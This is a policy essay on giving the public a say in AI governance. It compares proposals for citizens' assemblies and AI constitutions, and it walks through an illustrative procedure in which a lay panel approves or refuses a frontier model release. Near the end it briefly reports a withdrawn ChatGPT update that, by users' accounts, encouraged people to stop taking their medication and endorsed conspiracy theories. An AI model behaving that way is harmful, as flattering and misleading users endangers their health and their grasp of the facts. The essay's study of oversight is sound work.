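In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. Within months, the answers could yield a draft "constitution", a set of principles for AI. People would then debate the draft online, and national assemblies and a global one could amend or replace it. Landemore compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration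 of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. Those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips.

A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued for a global assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, that would set the pace of development. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Tech Policy Press), a more modest American proposal, describes a council of 100 representative people who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three AI constitutions but not draft any. Since some of the candidate constitutions would come from frontier developers, the companies would keep part of the advantage of setting the agenda.

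Two frameworks grade how much authority the public has. Mushkani proposes a "right to AI" with four tiers, building on an older "ladder" of participation that separates token consultation from real power. The proposal concerns AI in a city's public spaces, so residents might use it to contest software that scores their streets, but not to stop the release of a frontier model. The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues published in 2024, applies to AI companies. At the lower levels, a company consults the public and then decides for itself. At the higher levels, a democratic process makes binding decisions and eventually chooses which questions to decide. The framework measures how much decision-making power has been transferred to that process, but doesn't specify which decisions should be transferred first.

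The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has the strictest default. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The public could therefore keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that development would be safe and controllable. But the statement does not define buy-in, and a poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly could easily give different answers.

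| Proposal | What the public would decide | What that could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pull The Plug | Unspecified questions, in binding assemblies | Potentially anything British law can reach |
| Citizens' Track on AI | Recommendations to international talks | Nothing directly |
| Landemore's constitution | Principles for AI | Nothing directly, though defiance could be costly |
| Landemore and Tang | The pace of frontier development | Faster development, if companies and states comply |
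| Tech Policy Press' council | Which constitutions to select | Sets of rules, but no particular model |
| Mushkani's right to AI | Standards for a city's AI | A city's own use of a system |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Whether to accept the end of a ban | Development of superintelligence |

### Setting limits or judging releases

A public body could set general limits on risk or decide whether a particular model may go on sale. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, favours general limits. An assembly would decide what society values and how much risk society will bear, set limits on emergency action in advance, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because the work is urgent and may involve dangerous information.

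This division is sensible because one limit can cover dozens of models, members can debate it in public, and no company's launch date depends on the outcome. A body that reviewed every release would have to judge a new or updated model every couple of weeks.

But a limit only covers harms that somebody foresaw, and applying it takes more judgement than it seems. In the earlier example, 12 of 40 people planned a dangerous procedure with a model's help, compared with four of 40 without it. If an assembly had ruled that no model may raise the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, it would be unclear whether this model complied. The measured increase is 20 points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 37. The model would fail if the developer had to prove it was within the limit, but pass if the assessors had to prove it was over. An assembly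 that sets the limit but lets officials decide who has the burden of proof therefore leaves much of the decision to them.

Members may also have no firm view to express. At a workshop in Montréal, residents compared images from two versions of an image generator, one of which Mushkani's team had tuned to local preferences. They preferred the tuned version 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Mushkani argues against forcing such neutral answers into a preference. An assembly that is split or undecided between a limit of 5 points and one of 15 should be able to report that, because an average of 10 would falsely suggest that members had agreed.

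The best argument for judging releases individually is that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. A public body with little time should probably review open-weight releases first.

### Would the public get it wrong?

Sceptics argue that an assembly with a binding veto might block useful AI for bad reasons. They point to vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which many people have feared even though most of the relevant scientists consider them safe.

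The usual reply is that assembly members, unlike poll respondents, spend days hearing evidence before they vote. South Korea's panel voted to finish two nuclear reactors that the president had campaigned against. South Australia's jury rejected a nuclear waste store, but partly because it distrusted the government and because Aboriginal people had not consented, neither of which is a scientific mistake. These cases show that members do not always give in to fear of a technology, but two panels on nuclear questions cannot establish how often members would be right about AI.

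Less is also settled about frontier AI than about vaccines, so the public has fewer established facts to get wrong. Researchers have followed vaccinated people for decades, but specialists still disagree about how dangerous the next generation of models will be. Organisers can check that members understand the facts experts agree on, and a cautious vote on a question that divides experts is not evidence of ignorance.

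Members could also be too permissive. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Landemore, so most panels would include people who rely on it. Those members might find it hard to refuse a better version over a risk they had never seen.

### Rivals that the veto does not bind

If one country's public vetoes a model, companies elsewhere may still release a similar one. The country would then lose the benefits and still face many of the risks. Landemore and Tang describe "If we slow down, China wins" as the main argument American companies and officials use against binding rules.

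They reply that the race resembles a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters catch a stag if they cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two developers, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A developer should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that its rival will too. Nobody has to force it to slow down if it has good evidence that its rival is doing so.

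The argument depends on whether those numbers are realistic. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth 5, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, and reassurance won't help. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. A company that considers ruin unlikely, or expects its lead to be permanent, will disagree. Their view has some support inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have urged Washington to back an international slowdown, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress.

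Landemore and Tang also argue that evaluators brought in by the companies to apply limits the companies wrote cannot reassure a rival government. A global assembly might be a more credible witness because it has no stake in who wins. But its members cannot tell on their own whether a data centre in another country is training a forbidden model. They would need inspectors, and the US and Chinese governments would both have to let them in.

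A national veto is easier to defend where the choices of rival countries matter less. A country can reasonably refuse to let a chatbot run its benefits system, whatever other countries do, but it would achieve very little by refusing a model that anyone can download from abroad.

### Leaks and pressure

If 60 panel members read a secret file and each had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45%. If only five members read it, the chance would be about 5%. The other 55 would have to trust those five, who would at least be fellow members with no job at the company. A body that only sets general limits needs little secret information.

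Companies could also try to influence the panel. Landemore's consultation would run on the companies' own chatbots, and she cites an Economist investigation that found the values expressed by 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in 88 countries. She suggests having several companies' models work on the draft and check one another, but admits that a few companies would still control them all. Her later stages, in which people argue with each other, are a better safeguard.

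Campaigners can also shape the result. House of the People's *The People's Charter* describes an assembly of 85 people who met in London for three days in July 2025, with a programme set by a grassroots movement. More than 85% of them backed priorities that included taxing wealth and cutting ties with Israel. Members may well have held these views already, but opponents can easily dismiss the vote because a movement set the programme. The organisers later chose AI as the topic of a second sitting. Pull The Plug planned to follow a march in London on 5 December 2026 with a discussion of the results of what it calls the country's first major citizens' assembly on AI. If a government will treat an assembly's verdict as binding, somebody other than the campaigners should choose the witnesses.

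Selecting members by lot offers some protection against lobbying. Claudia Chwalisz, founder of the democracy organisation DemNext, argued on the podcast Denizen that members who cannot be re-elected have no campaigns to finance, so lobbyists have less influence over them. A company could still offer a member a job afterwards, but a law could forbid this for a few years and keep members' names private until they had voted. Referendums are harder to protect. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes how political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. Anyone who wanted to lift a ban on superintelligence by showing "public buy-in" could use the same methods.

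### Why not leave it to parliament?

The most serious objection to a binding assembly is that voters cannot remove its members for a bad decision about AI, as they can a legislator. The objection applies especially when the government must enact every recommendation the assembly makes.

DemNext's *ai governance* argues that technology companies, experts or politicians alone should not settle such questions, and that drawing members by lot lets people take turns at deciding. The eleven MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee are as much a lay body as a jury, since voters did not choose them for their knowledge of machine learning. In November 2026, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in how Britain controls AI, including the lack of a "power to stop" and the need for stronger safeguards where a release is irreversible.

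An elected parliament could fill those gaps by giving the veto to a regulator instead of a citizens' panel. But a panel would add members who have weeks to study one question and no party to obey. Parliament can get these benefits and keep its authority if it creates the panel by law, defines what the panel may refuse and keeps a right to override it. The panel's veto would still bind the developer.

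### One release from start to finish: an illustration

The procedure below is an illustration, and no country has adopted it. Suppose a parliament creates a panel of 60 residents, drawn by lot for two-year terms, and bans the release of any major new frontier model in the country without the panel's approval. A developer wants to offer a new model as an online service and to publish its weights.

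The panel set its limits the year before. A model may not raise untrained people's success rate in planning a dangerous biological procedure by more than 10 percentage points, and the developer must prove that it doesn't. The nearest precedent is in Snohomish County, where members of a citizens' assembly proposed an error rate above which the county should stop using an AI system. The comparison fails on scale because Snohomish's limit would apply to the county's own tools, while a model's published weights could endanger people worldwide who had no chance of being drawn for the panel.

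**Assessment.** Independent assessors, paid through a levy on the industry, have a legal right to examine the model and the developer's records. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this, but METR is there by invitation, and Anthropic could redact the evidence that METR found most informative. Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund shows how an industry can pay for scrutiny without choosing the advisers. In the illustration, five panel members chosen by lot read the full report and tell the others whether the public summary is fair.

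The assessors find that four of 40 people succeed without the online service and five of 40 succeed with it. The service's safeguards block most dangerous requests, but anyone holding the weights could remove the safeguards. Without them, 12 of 40 people succeed.

**Challenge.** Two experts question the report, one on the developer's behalf and one assigned to argue against release. The second points out that the groups are too small. The online service's true effect could be anything from no increase to about 16 points, so the developer has not proved that it is within the limit. The assessors repeat the test with 400 people in each group, and 50 succeed with the service, 40 with no model and 120 with the safeguards removed. The new results indicate that the service adds at most about 7 points and the model without safeguards adds at least 15.

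Cambridge's review board and the debate experiments both support using opposing experts. But Cambridge is a weaker precedent for frontier AI because its scientists argued in public, where any colleague could correct them. With frontier AI, both experts need clearance to see the evidence, and many of the people who understand it well enough have worked for a developer.

The panel has 30 days to decide after receiving a complete file. It approves the online service on condition that the safeguards stay on, and refuses publication of the weights. Failure to decide would have counted as a refusal, so reserve members stand by in case of illness. American research ethics boards have similar powers, but experts hold most of the votes on them. The boards can also suspend a study that goes wrong, whereas nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. This is a good reason to demand stronger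 proof before approving publication.

If the developer appeals the panel's refusal, the government may set it aside only if it publishes its reasons and parliament agrees. Germany's conciliation boards can override a works council, and Sweden's government could in some cases override a municipality's veto of a nuclear waste site. Both can act on evidence that the losing side has seen, but a government that overrode the panel might have to withhold its main reason, such as a military use of the model. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. A court can strike out a works agreement years later, but by then people would have copied a model's published weights many times. The law should therefore require a delay, perhaps of 60 days, between an override and publication of the weights, so that a court can hear a challenge first.

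Six months later, the developer wants the model to order laboratory supplies by itself. The approval does not cover this major change, so the old version stays online while the panel considers the new one. German works councils and Oakland's city council also get to decide again when a system gains new ways to monitor people. But those systems change only occasionally, while a frontier developer may make small changes every week, and somebody has to decide which changes count as major.

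Reports from users could reveal changes that the developer missed or played down. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, about a week after users began complaining that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. They propose a permanent system that collects such reports and looks for patterns, similar to the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which an unusual number of reports about a vaccine leads to an investigation.

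OpenAI noticed the problem because posts about it spread widely online. As Dai and colleagues point out, a fault that harms only a few people may never attract that attention. A formal reporting system would help catch such faults, but campaigners or a competitor could flood it with complaints. In the illustration, the assessors therefore retest the model after a surge of reports, and its approval lapses only if they find that it has exceeded the panel's limit.
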